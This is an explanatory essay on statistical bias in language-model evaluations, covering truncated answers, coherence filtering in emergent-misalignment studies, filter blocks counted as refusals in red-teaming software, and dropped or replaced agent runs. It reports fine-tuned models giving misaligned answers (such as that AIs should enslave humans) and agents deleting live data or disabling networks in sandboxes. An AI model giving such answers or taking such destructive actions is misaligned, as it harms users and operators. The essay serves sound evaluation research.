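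If 180 of the 300 truncated answers would have become hazardous, the true rate is 250/1,000, or 25%. The error is then 16.5 points, 11 times the audit's estimate. If a and b had been equal, that estimate would have been zero no matter how many answers the limit truncated.

Counting all 300 truncated answers as hazardous gives a worst-case upper bound of 37%. The audit is still useful as a quick warning, since a large product means that how truncated answers are handled matters, though a small product means only that dropping them would barely change the reported score.

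### Limits that are part of the question

Whether a truncated answer counts as missing or wrong depends on why the limit is there. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the token limit as part of what they tested. They asked ten models to judge statements about contracts, such as whether a party may copy confidential information, and compared cost and response time as well as accuracy. The two Qwen models had 32,768 tokens for reasoning and final labels together. If a model ran out of tokens before giving the labels, the researchers kept the case in the denominator as a failure.

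That suits their purpose, because a law firm that bought the same setup would pay for the tokens and get no labels. The results from Nie and colleagues can be read the same way. For a company whose service allows 512 tokens per answer, the reasoning mode really is worse at school maths problems. If the service also extracts numbers from truncated text, the relevant score is 56.9%.

A token limit seems to be part of the research question if the researchers can say who would face it and chose it before seeing the results. A limit is arbitrary if it is the testing software's default or was copied from a study of older models that wrote less. Time limits for agents need the same justification.

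A test of how well a model can work within a limit, such as 256 tokens, would have to state the limit in the prompt so that the model could plan its answer, as students do in a timed exam. Guedes de Souza and Panisson told the models to show their complete reasoning and did not mention a limit, so the scores at 256 tokens measure how brief a model happens to be.

### Choosing a limit and re-running

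If an experiment isn't studying the token limit, the limit should be high enough that it rarely truncates responses. Garg and Sagtani recommend keeping truncation below 5% and reporting the rate. This target is reasonable for a single score, because truncation could then change it by at most five points. It is too loose for comparing two models that are three points apart, particularly if only one of them writes long answers.

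Researchers can use a pilot run to choose a token limit. They give each model a sample of questions with a limit well above the likely choice, record the answer lengths, and pick a limit that nearly all the answers fit within. The pilot needs a high limit because a truncated answer shows only that the full answer would have been longer. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random pilots of 50 GSM8K questions each, and these predicted accuracy across a range of limits with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

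Fifty questions are too few to confirm a low truncation rate. Even if the model finishes all 50 answers, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 60 answers with none truncated. The pilot also needs to include the hardest questions and the wordiest model, since these will reach the limit first.

The same token limit can be ample for one benchmark and too low for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested eight models with a limit of 32,768 tokens, counting two Qwen models twice because each ran with and without reasoning. On MATH-500, between 0.08% and 0.88% of a model's answers exceeded this limit. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the range was 0.28% to 11.39%.

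Olmo-3-Think-7B ran out of tokens on 11.39% of its AIME answers, the highest rate on that benchmark, but on only about 1.8% of its answers across all five of the study's benchmarks, because AIME supplied fewer than a tenth of them. A combined rate would have hidden the AIME truncation. Olmo-3-Think-7B scored 70.8% on AIME, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning scored 72.2% with 9.2% of its answers truncated. Even at 32,768 tokens, the limit could have determined which of the two models scored higher. Althoubi advises researchers to report the limit and the truncation rate for each dataset, and the share of usable answers alongside every accuracy figure.

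Resending only the truncated questions with a higher limit introduces a new bias if the model's answers vary between attempts, though it seems to be the cheapest way to repair a run with too many truncated answers. Suppose a model finishes a certain question within the old limit 60% of the time, and 90% of those answers are right. The other 40% of its answers are longer, and 30% of them would be right if the model could finish. With a higher limit from the start, it would be right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, or 66% of the time. Resending the question only after a truncated answer gives the model a second attempt in those cases, which raises its score to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 80%.

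Repeating only the truncated attempts gives a higher figure. The 54% of cases in which the model finished and was right still count, and the 40% that were truncated each get a new attempt, which may be short this time and has a 66% chance of success. The total is 54% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 80%. This is 14 points above the 66% success rate because long, unpromising attempts have been replaced with new ones. In a comparison, the model that had more answers truncated gets more of these new attempts. Re-running every question for every model at the new limit removes the advantage.

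Partial re-runs may be unsafe even at temperature zero. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found 1,193 pairs of answers in which a model was right under a lower token limit and wrong under a higher one, although it had finished both times. They attribute this to overthinking. But their prompts did not mention the limit, and a limit only cuts off text as the model generates it. If the outputs were fully repeatable, an answer that finished within 256 tokens would be identical with 4,096 allowed. The changes therefore more likely come from variation between calls to the service. LLaMA-3 8B, which the researchers ran through three different providers, accounts for 712 of the pairs.

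A single run at the highest limit avoids both problems. If the log records the length of each answer, the researcher can calculate the score at every lower limit by counting longer answers as truncated. Guedes de Souza and Panisson could have calculated their whole table from the 8,068 answers at 4,096 tokens, a seventh of the total, and variation between calls would not have contributed to the differences between limits. If the highest limit is also too low and the model runs on the researcher's own computers, the software can continue each truncated answer from where it stopped, without giving the model a second attempt.

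## Emergent misalignment: a rate counted among coherent answers only

Researchers sometimes discard answers that arrived in full. In studies of emergent misalignment, they usually exclude answers that a grader finds incoherent and calculate the rate of harmful answers from the rest.

Emergent misalignment is an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (in conflict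 with human values), compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have a similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples. The rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original February 2025 preprint found a rate of 20% on the eight selected questions but only 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

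### How an answer gets its score

Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer twice on a scale from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. They calculated each score as the average of the possible numbers, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each. According to the paper's supplement, they excluded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and classified the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The coherence score does not measure whether an answer is right, so a clear but false or malicious answer can score 100.

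The alignment grader can also reply with a word instead of a number: CODE if the answer is unrelated Python code, or REFUSAL if the model very clearly declined. These answers have no alignment score, so researchers have to decide whether to keep them in the denominator. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues dropped them in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). If 100 coherent answers include 20 refusals and 8 misaligned answers, the misaligned rate is 10% without the refusals and 8% with them.

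In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) decided whether to count refusals in the denominator based on the behaviour they were measuring. They kept refusals for dangerous content and three similar behaviours, because refusing is the right response there. For hallucination and three others, the grader has to compare the answer with a fact or a reference answer, and a refusal contains nothing to compare, so they dropped refusals and reported the refusal rate separately.

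### Two rates from the same answers

The usual rate is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. Researchers can also calculate the share of all answers that are both coherent and misaligned. The two are connected by a simple product:

share of all answers = share that are coherent × rate among coherent answers

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, published the counts needed for both. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, one of unpopular tastes in art and music and the other of correct answers that mention excrement. Each model then answered the eight questions 150 times.

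| | Unpopular tastes | Excrement |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Coherent answers | 918 (76.5%) | 1,039 (86.6%) |
| Coherent and misaligned | 54 | 47 |
| Rate among coherent answers | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Share of all answers | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The first model's rate of misaligned answers is 30% higher than the second's among coherent answers, but only 15% higher among all answers. Half of the 30% difference arises because fewer of the first model's answers were coherent, which shrinks its denominator. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

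With a wider gap in coherence, the two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A gives 900 coherent answers out of 1,000, of which 90 are misaligned, and model B gives 500 out of 1,000, of which 75 are misaligned. B is worse among coherent answers (15% to A's 10%), but A is worse among all answers (9% to B's 7.5%). Users would receive more coherent, harmful answers from A, though they would have more reason to distrust any given coherent answer from B.

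Neither rate is enough to decide which model is more misaligned. A commenter on *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, by Hao and Andrews (2026), asked whether a model that often gives stupid, barely coherent and very misaligned answers is worse than one that rarely gives clever, malicious ones. That depends on which behavior worries the reader more, so a study should publish the counts.

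### Reasons to exclude incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write sensible text. A grader may give garbled text a low alignment score, even though such text is poor evidence that the model has adopted harmful aims. Without a filter, a study could count this damage as misalignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives this reason for its threshold and adds that the filter also excludes refusals that might score low on alignment. The filter probably doesn't exclude refusals reliably, because a polite refusal is clear and relevant and should score high on coherence.

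Betley and colleagues also used the coherence filter to exclude answers whose only fault was insecure code. They fine-tuned a base model, one not yet trained to act as an assistant, and it often inserted insecure code into otherwise harmless answers. The grader usually rated these answers coherent and misaligned, but the researchers did not count them as emergent misalignment because the model had been trained to write such code. They raised the coherence threshold for base models from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something worse than insecure code.

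This makes sense for judging whether the effect exists in base models, but it makes their results harder to compare with the assistants'. The fine-tuned base models had a higher misaligned rate than the fine-tuned assistants, but if the assistants' answers only had to score 50, the two rates were calculated from answers selected differently. Betley and colleagues advise caution about the absolute figures, because insecure code and emergent misalignment are hard to tell apart here.

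### When training changes coherence

The filter can bias comparisons between models when the training under study also changes how often a model is coherent. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare quality of life among survivors in the two arms of a trial. If the drug affects who survives, the two groups of survivors are different kinds of patients, even though the researchers assigned treatments at random.

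Suppose a model gives 1,000 coherent answers, 200 of them misaligned, and a team then trains it further to make it safer. The training does not change what the model tends to say, but it garbles 60% of the answers that would have been misaligned and 10% of the others. That leaves 800 coherent answers, 80 of them misaligned. The misaligned share of coherent answers falls from 20% to 10%, and the misaligned share of all answers falls from 20% to 8%, so the training seems to have worked by either measure.

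Now suppose the training garbles 10% of the misaligned answers and 60% of the others. That leaves 180 misaligned and 320 other coherent answers, so the usual rate rises from 20% to 36% while the misaligned share of all answers falls to 18%. Using the same data, one team could report that the training backfired and another that it helped slightly.

Worst-case bounds are harder to interpret here than for truncation. The model would have finished a truncated answer if it had been given more tokens, but a garbled answer may have no coherent version, just as a patient who has died has no quality of life to measure. Counting all 282 excluded answers from Gupta and colleagues' first model as misaligned would give an upper bound of 28%, but it isn't clear what that rate would measure.

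Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and average coherence fell in all eight. The drop ranged from 0.1 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B to 26.5 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers warn that a large drop leaves a smaller and "possibly skewed subset" of answers to score.

They measure misalignment as the increase in the misaligned rate divided by the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average, 0.565, and lost 23 points of coherence. Qwen3-8B lost more coherence but averaged only 0.236, so a larger loss of coherence does not always come with more misalignment. Excluding incoherent answers may still have affected the comparison between models. Gemma-3-12B averaged 0.220, just behind Qwen3-8B, but lost only 14.2 points of coherence. The 0.016 gap between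 them could easily depend on which answers the filter removed.

Domingues and colleagues recalculated the results using only the test items that had scores for both the original and the fine-tuned model. The order of the eight models stayed the same, so the ranking did not come from comparing different questions before and after training. The filter could still bias the results within a question, because each model answered each open-ended question ten times, and the coherent answers may differ from the ones the filter removed.

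Reporting coherence alongside the misaligned rate can also rule out some explanations for a change in that rate. Nadaf found a pattern in a model's internal activity that seemed to carry misalignment, then suppressed that pattern during fine-tuning. The share of answers that were coherent and misaligned fell from 27.7% to zero. A model that wrote only gibberish would also score zero, but average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so garbling does not explain the fall.

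Some results are too large for selection to explain. Removing answers cannot create misaligned ones, so the filter cannot have produced the rise from 0% to 20% in GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The misaligned rate was 22.3% when the prompt told the model to answer inside a code template, and below 0.4% when it did not. For selection alone to turn 0.4% into 22.3%, the researchers would have had to exclude about 99% of the harmless answers given with the template and none of the misaligned ones. Much less selection could explain a difference of one or two points between models.

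### Changing the thresholds and the grader

Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers in several ways to measure how much the rate depends on the scoring. For a model that another team had fine-tuned on legal data, 26.87% of answers counted as misaligned when the cutoff was a score below 30, and 42.00% when it included 30. The grader had given about one answer in seven a score of exactly 30. Nadaf found that a different grader also repeated a few scores, using only about ten distinct values for alignment. Averaging over the grader's probabilities, as Betley and colleagues do, solves this problem. With that method, the legal model's rate was 32.71% under either cutoff.

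Averaging does not remove differences between graders. When Gupta and colleagues switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, using single scores strictly below 30, the rate for the model trained on unpopular tastes rose from 3.72% to 8.02%. That increase is more than three times the gap between their two models in the table above. They conclude that rates from studies with different graders are not comparable.

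The direction of an effect can be much more stable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether training a model to be more consistent changes its misaligned rate. The researchers had stored 509,453 alignment scores, so they could apply five alignment thresholds between 20 and 40 without rerunning the grader. At every threshold, more than 96% of the comparisons agreed in direction, nearly always showing less misalignment after the training. But answers scoring below 20, the most severely misaligned, declined less. The researchers suggest that the training may mainly suppress incoherent or unstable misaligned answers. If so, the measured benefit would depend on the coherence threshold, but this test varied only the alignment threshold. Domingues and colleagues' design varies both, combining three coherence thresholds with five alignment thresholds.

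Coherence graders make mistakes too. In one of Domingues and colleagues' tests, the user asks whether the model is sure of an earlier answer. The grader was given this question but not the conversation before it, so it could mark a sensible one-letter reply as incoherent. Coherence scores improved once the researchers included the earlier conversation. Without that correction, the filter would have removed short replies for reasons unrelated to their quality.

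Audits of alignment graders have found that they both miss misaligned answers and wrongly flag others. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies misalignment caused by harmful examples in the prompt, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with human graders on 320 answers. The published accuracy figures imply that Claude caught 40 of the 47 answers that humans judged misaligned and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 273. In a second sample of 80 answers, which deliberately included borderline cases, it correctly flagged 14 misaligned answers, missed 20, and wrongly flagged none.

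Such errors lower high rates and raise low ones. If the error rates from the first sample held elsewhere, a true misaligned rate of 20% would be measured as 17.9%, because missed answers would outnumber false alarms. A true rate of 2% would be measured as 2.8%, and almost two-fifths of the flagged answers would be false alarms. The two errors cancel at a true rate of about 7%, though this figure is rough because the sample had only three false alarms. Many of the rates that researchers compare are lower than 7%.

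Hao and Andrews fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, and the standard grader flagged some of the model's answers as emergent misalignment. When they read flagged answers by hand, they found overcounting. Some of the answers treated a serious question as fiction, and others were written in a database language. One seemed to reflect only a gap in the model's knowledge about the danger of putting a metal rod into an electrical outlet. The rates fell when Hao and Andrews described the training data to the grader and told it to look for a broader change in character. A more accurate grader would not resolve all of this disagreement, because some of it is about what should count as emergent misalignment.

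Two graders can also agree with each other and still differ from people. Domingues and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini as graders and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The graders' average kappa was 0.80 with each other but only about 0.6 with a human. Only one person labelled the answers, so some of the shortfall may reflect that person's judgement.

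### Filter blocks counted as the model's refusals

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, known as red-teaming, can have a similar fault. Developers often run these tests with software that sends the requests and labels the replies, such as Microsoft's PyRIT. According to Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer*, PyRIT labels any reply blocked by the provider's content filter as a refusal, without sending it to a grader.

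This rule suits a refusal rate for the whole service, but not one for the model alone, because it counts the filter's blocks as refusals by the model. Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful requests. The filter blocks 300, and the model refuses 560 of the other 700. The software reports a refusal rate of 86%, although the model refused only 80% of the requests that reached it. The worst-case bounds on the model's refusal rate without the filter are 56% and 86%. If the model would have refused half of the blocked requests, the rate would be 71%, and a company that ran the same model without the filter would find it much less safe than it expected from the test.

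If the filter stopped an answer that the model had already begun to write, the model may have been complying with the request, so labeling the response a refusal could record the opposite of what happened. In a test with harmless requests, where refusals count against the model, the same label lowers the model's score when the filter is overcautious. LatchBio's refusal rates for Fable 5.1 also combined filter blocks with the model's own refusals.

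PyRIT marks a blocked reply with the error value "blocked", so a researcher can separate filter blocks from written refusals afterwards. Irrelevant replies are harder to separate from refusals, because PyRIT's grader also labels an off-topic reply as a refusal when it is given the user's request. Microsoft's example is a guacamole recipe given in reply to a question about renewable energy. If fine-tuning has made a model incoherent, some of its confused replies to harmful requests could therefore raise its refusal rate, while a study of emergent misalignment would probably exclude them.

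## Timeouts and infrastructure failures in agent benchmarks

An agent's run can fail in more ways than a single call can. The agent may call the model dozens of times over minutes or hours, and between calls it runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the testers set up. The model provider can drop a call, the sandbox can fail to start or run out of memory, and the run can reach its time limit before the agent finishes. Testers often can't tell from the log whether the agent or the test system was at fault.

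### Telling an agent's failure from the system's

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) asked agents to speed up scientific programs. One agent's program took 11 minutes with the default number of threads (parallel streams of work) and 1.5 seconds with four. The sandbox gave it four processor cores, but the default was based on all 192 cores of the host machine. If the run had timed out, a tester could have blamed the sandbox for showing the wrong number of cores or the agent for not checking.

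Memory limits cause similar disputes. When a program exceeds its limit, the system usually kills it and records exit code 137. The same code appears when the testers' cluster forcibly cancels a job, so the code alone doesn't identify the cause. Even a real memory failure may not be the agent's fault, because the limit may be too tight for any correct solution.

One useful check is to run a known correct solution in the same sandbox. If the solution fails, the agent is not to blame. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this check in an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. They found defects in 28 tasks, and some tasks had more than one. In 16, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the task's release. Eight had faults in the environment,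 mostly overly tight limits on memory, time or processors. For the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, they raised the tight limits to at least 1.5 times what the correct solution and the tests had needed.

The check has limits, because an agent may choose a valid method that needs more memory than the known solution. Faults can also produce false passes. In one task, a broken setup left the tests with nothing to compare answers against, so wrong answers passed. After the repair, the task's pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

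Failures can also arise during grading, after the agent has finished. Liu and colleagues regraded 173 final programs from two agents twice with the same software. Ten received a different correctness verdict the second time. Seven of these had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three each had one failed run.

### The trials removed from the Terminal-Bench analysis

Buchanan and colleagues also sorted trials, each a single attempt at a task, by how they ended. They kept trials in which the agent passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time, and removed those that ended in an infrastructure error, such as a provider interruption, a login error, a sandbox crash or a timeout during setup. This removed roughly 27% of trials. Buchanan and colleagues describe this filter only for their breakdown of outcomes, so it is unclear whether the accuracy scores elsewhere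 in the paper come from the same trials.

They call the filter conservative, and it does keep agents from being penalized for faults they did not cause. But a pass rate calculated from the remaining trials is a complete-case analysis, so it is unbiased only if the removed trials would have passed about as often.

This assumption can fail even if faults occur at random, because longer runs are more likely to encounter one. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) found that failed runs tend to be longer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 26.9 turns when it failed and 10.1 when it succeeded. The averages for GPT-5.4 were 10.4 and 7.1.

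Suppose Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 can each solve half the tasks, and each turn has a 1% chance of a fault that ends the run. If every run had the average length for its model and outcome, 90% of Opus 4.6's successful runs would finish without a fault (0.99^10.1), but only 76% of its failed runs would (0.99^26.9). If the runs lost to faults were removed, its observed pass rate would be 0.903/(0.903 + 0.763), or 54.2%. For GPT-5.4, 93% of successful runs and 90% of failed runs would finish, giving 50.8%. Removing the lost runs would therefore create a gap of more than three points between two equally good models.

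Some faults also affect one agent program but not another. Claude Code crashed in Terminal-Bench 2.0's sandboxes because they lacked a common package of system tools. The AI company Z.ai fixed this and other environment faults, and reported that the fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. If testers had instead removed the crashed trials, the score would have covered only the trials in which Claude Code happened not to crash.

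An agent can also cause an error that looks like an infrastructure fault. If the agent starts a program that uses up the sandbox's memory or cuts the network connection, the test software may record only a crash. Filtering out that run would then remove a genuine failure by the agent and raise its pass rate.

The size of these effects is unknown because Buchanan and colleagues do not say how the 27% divides among agents, tasks and causes. If an agent lost 27% of its trials and passed 60% of the rest, the worst-case bounds on its pass rate would be 44% if every lost trial counted as a failure and 71% if every one counted as a pass.

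The first test of the filter would be a table of removed trials by agent, task and cause. If every agent lost about the same share of its trials on each task, differences between tasks could not explain the rankings. The table should also separate faults before the agent's first action from later ones. An early fault can't depend on anything the agent did in that run, so removing the trial is usually safe.

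For later faults, the testers could replay the agent's recorded commands in a fresh sandbox. If the sandbox crashes again at the same command, that command is probably the cause. The testers could also rerun the removed trials from the start, but this would show only how often the agent passes the task in general, not whether the lost attempts had been going badly.

### What a timeout measures

Buchanan and colleagues kept timeouts because they considered them a result of the agent's own work. The test software graded whatever the agent had left in the sandbox when time ran out, and 11.8% of the graded timeouts passed. In many of the passing runs, the agent had probably finished the task and was still checking its work.

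Scoring every timeout as a failure would therefore lower the results, and more so for slower agents. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its trials and half of its failures are timeouts, so failed timeouts are 20% of all trials. If 88.2% of its timeouts fail, the 11.8% that pass are 2.7% of all trials, and scoring them as zero would cut the pass rate from 60% to 57.3%.

A trial that times out but still passes also belongs to two outcome categories. Buchanan and colleagues describe their categories of pass, wrong answer and timeout as mutually exclusive, but do not say how they classified these trials. A log can avoid the problem by recording how the trial ended separately from whether the work passed.

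More than half of the failed trials in their data ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% for agents using Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for those using Claude Code, though these programs ran different models. The researchers raised the time limit in steps, up to 32 times the original, to find out whether the agents could have solved the tasks with more time.

At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own agent software. Most of that gap closed at the longest limit, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had therefore mainly made the models faster, which a reader of the standard scores could have mistaken for greater ability.

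At the longest time limit, few runs still timed out except those of the smallest models, but some tasks remained unsolved. The remaining failures were mostly real failures to solve the task under any of the limits tested.

Timeouts can also hide faults in the provider's service. If the provider is overloaded, the agent software may wait and resend the call several times while the clock keeps running. The log may then show an agent timeout even though the provider caused much of the delay. A tester can check for this by recording how long each run spent waiting for failed or repeated calls. If the study is not about the reliability of the service, the tester could also stop the clock during those waits.

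### Memory and processing power

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to ZenML's summary, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six resource configurations, and the one with the most resources scored 6 percentage points higher than the one with the least, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

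Each benchmark task specifies the resources it should have. When Anthropic let tasks use up to three times that amount, the infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. Scores rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

The higher ceiling prevented errors in about 3.7% of runs. If errors had counted as failures and all of these runs had then passed, the score would have risen by about 3.7 points. The observed rise was small and gives no sign that nearly all of them passed. Many might have failed even without the errors, but the rise is within chance variation, so we can't tell from it how many.

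At three times the specified resources, only 2.1% of runs still failed because of infrastructure errors, so preventing all of these errors could add at most 2.1 points. Any larger gain from adding more resources must have come from agents using them to solve more tasks. ZenML's summary describes the same pattern, with more stable runs up to three times the specification and more solved tasks beyond it.

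Raising the memory limit may therefore make the test easier as well as more reliable. Anthropic advises guaranteeing each task a minimum and setting a higher ceiling, with the two chosen so that scores at either level differ by no more than noise. Buchanan and colleagues note that, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic guaranteed each task the specified amount and allowed up to three times as much.

Ordinary variation between runs can be just as large. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software problems. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. With only one run per task, a tester could hardly tell whether a change of a few points came from the model, the memory limit or luck.

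### Replacing lost runs

Testers can also replace lost runs instead of dropping them. Liu and colleagues did this in the first version of Accelerate Bench and published a full account of what happened to the runs. Eight agents each had to complete 32 tasks three times, which required 768 completed runs.

| What happened to the run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Scored | 768 |
| Provider's API failed after all retries | 215 |
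| Infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 |
| Infrastructure error during the run | 18 |
| Cause of error unclear | 4 |
| Grading result missing or faulty | 4 |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 |
| Replaced by a continuation of the same run | 13 |

The five kinds of error account for 349 of the 1,195 runs in the table, or 29%, which is close to the share that Buchanan and colleagues removed. The testers lost more runs to the provider's API than to all the other faults combined. Without the table, a reader would see 768 complete results and have no reason to suspect that other runs had failed.

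The rule counts timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's own results. As in the Terminal-Bench analysis, the grading software still grades the work an agent leaves at a timeout. For each agent and task, Liu and colleagues used the three most recent valid runs regardless of score, which prevents testers from picking the best results. Using the three earliest valid runs would have been slightly safer, because later runs exist only if someone decided to run more.

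Some replacements continued an interrupted run from its saved history, with a fresh limit of eight hours. An earlier set of 842 runs included 91 continuations, and in 10 of them the two parts together took more than eight hours. Provider faults could therefore give an agent extra time. The effect was probably small overall, but continuations were unevenly spread. Among the agents that ran only once per task, Kimi K3 had continuations on 16 of 32 tasks, GLM-5.3 had one, and the other two had none.

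A later scoring step did depend on the results, because Liu and colleagues reported the run with the middle score of the three for each task. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the middle run is a success with probability 3p² − 2p³, so an 80% success rate becomes about 90% and a 20% rate becomes about 10%. Reporting the middle run therefore understates how often reliable agents fail and how often unreliable ones succeed.

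In the published scores, using the middle runs instead of averaging all three widened the gap between GLM-5.2 and Hy3 from 6 points to 10. GLM-5.2 averaged 17.8% and Hy3 averaged 11.8% over all three runs, but they scored 19.9% and 9.8% with the middle runs. Four other agents ran only once per task, so their scores did not involve choosing a middle run.

Version 1.1 has a simpler rule. Each agent runs once per task, and if an infrastructure or API failure leaves no valid result, a replacement run fixed in advance counts instead, whatever its score. The testers also plan to release every run, including the failed and replaced ones. Replacement can still favour some agents if long runs fail more often, because the new attempt may be shorter. The same problem can arise when researchers retry truncated answers.

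### Rules that give no second chance

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows far fewer replacements. It tests whether agents can repair computer systems, usually within 30 minutes, for example by recovering a damaged database. If the sandbox fails to start or the agent software fails to install, the researchers try again without recording a score, but they count every attempt once the agent has started work.

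An agent in this test has full control of the machines and can easily break them. Some agents deleted live data on a database server, and others disabled a network connection. Gao and colleagues grade the resulting state, so an agent can't get another attempt by wrecking its environment. If the damage prevents the grading software from running, the attempt scores zero.

This rule suits system repair, since an engineer who destroys a server has failed at the job. But it also counts a provider outage halfway through a run against the agent. The main results do not distinguish these cases from ordinary failures, so a reader can't tell how many there were. It would help to report separately how many attempts ended in a provider error and how many the software could not grade.

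O'Connor also keeps errors in the denominator, but reports how many there were. He tested whether models could control their own work by writing programs in SPELL, a language he designed. A model's run counted as an error if it timed out or ended with a recorded error. The table gives his counts for 32 Terminal-Bench tasks, with rates calculated assuming that no run with an error solved its task.

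| Model | Solved | Errors | Errors count as failures | Errors dropped | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 53.1% | 65.4% | 53.1% to 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 5 | 53.1% | 63.0% | 53.1% to 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 13 | 40.6% | 68.4% | 40.6% to 81.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 13 | 7 | 40.6% | 52.0% | 40.6% to 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 | 12 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 37.5% to 75.0% |
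| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 10 | 37.5% | 54.5% | 37.5% to 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 7 | 37.5% | 48.0% | 37.5% to 59.4% |

Dropping the errors would move Fable 5 from 12.5 points behind the two GPT models to first place. With so few tasks, either lead could be due to chance, but the change in order comes entirely from how errors are handled. At least seven of Fable 5's runs ended in refusals by the provider, and similar blocks also complicated its other benchmark scores.

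Other errors were the models' own. In earlier tests, some models wrote invalid SPELL programs, for instance by using a command the language doesn't have. Dropping these errors would remove the failures O'Connor wanted to measure. Keeping them all makes sense for his main question, whether existing models can use SPELL, but makes the scores less useful for comparing how well the models write code.

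He made one exception. In a second test, on SWE-bench Lite, the software failed to build the sandbox for one of the 32 tasks regardless of the model, so he dropped that task for all of them. Liu and colleagues also dropped three proposed tasks on which every program would have scored zero. These exclusions apply equally to every model, as does removing the impossible River Crossing puzzles.

| Study | Infrastructure failure | Timeout | Failure caused by the agent |
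|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Dropped | Graded and kept | May be dropped if recorded as a sandbox crash |
| Liu and colleagues | Replaced | Graded and kept | Scored |
| Gao and colleagues | Retried only before the agent starts | Graded and kept | Graded, or zero if grading is impossible |
| O'Connor | Kept as an error, unless it affects every model | Kept as an error | Kept |

Of these rules, InfraBench's is the hardest for an agent to exploit, and Accelerate Bench version 1.1's is the fairest to an agent whose provider is unreliable. A benchmark could combine them by replacing a run after the agent has started only if records from outside the sandbox show a fault, such as an outage confirmed by the provider. The agent could not produce that evidence by damaging its own environment.

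### Provider errors without a sandbox

With plain API calls, it can also be unclear whether the model or the service caused a failure. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 requests, sending each request ten times. Each request required the model to call a software function with the right inputs. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced a long string of nonsense in mixed scripts, and the provider rejected it before it reached the grader. This could look like a fault in the service, although the model had caused it.

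Chen and colleagues record malformed and truncated outputs separately and count them as wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave 130 malformed outputs in 1,500 calls, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B gave 20. Their published scores were about 72% and 81%, respectively. Dropping the malformed outputs as technical errors would have raised the scores to about 78% and 82%, shrinking the gap from roughly ten points to four.

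Chen and colleagues planned to drop a request from all ten runs if its call couldn't be recovered in one of them, so that every run would cover the same questions. They never had to do this. Each lost call would also have discarded nine good answers, and these losses would add up if service faults were common.

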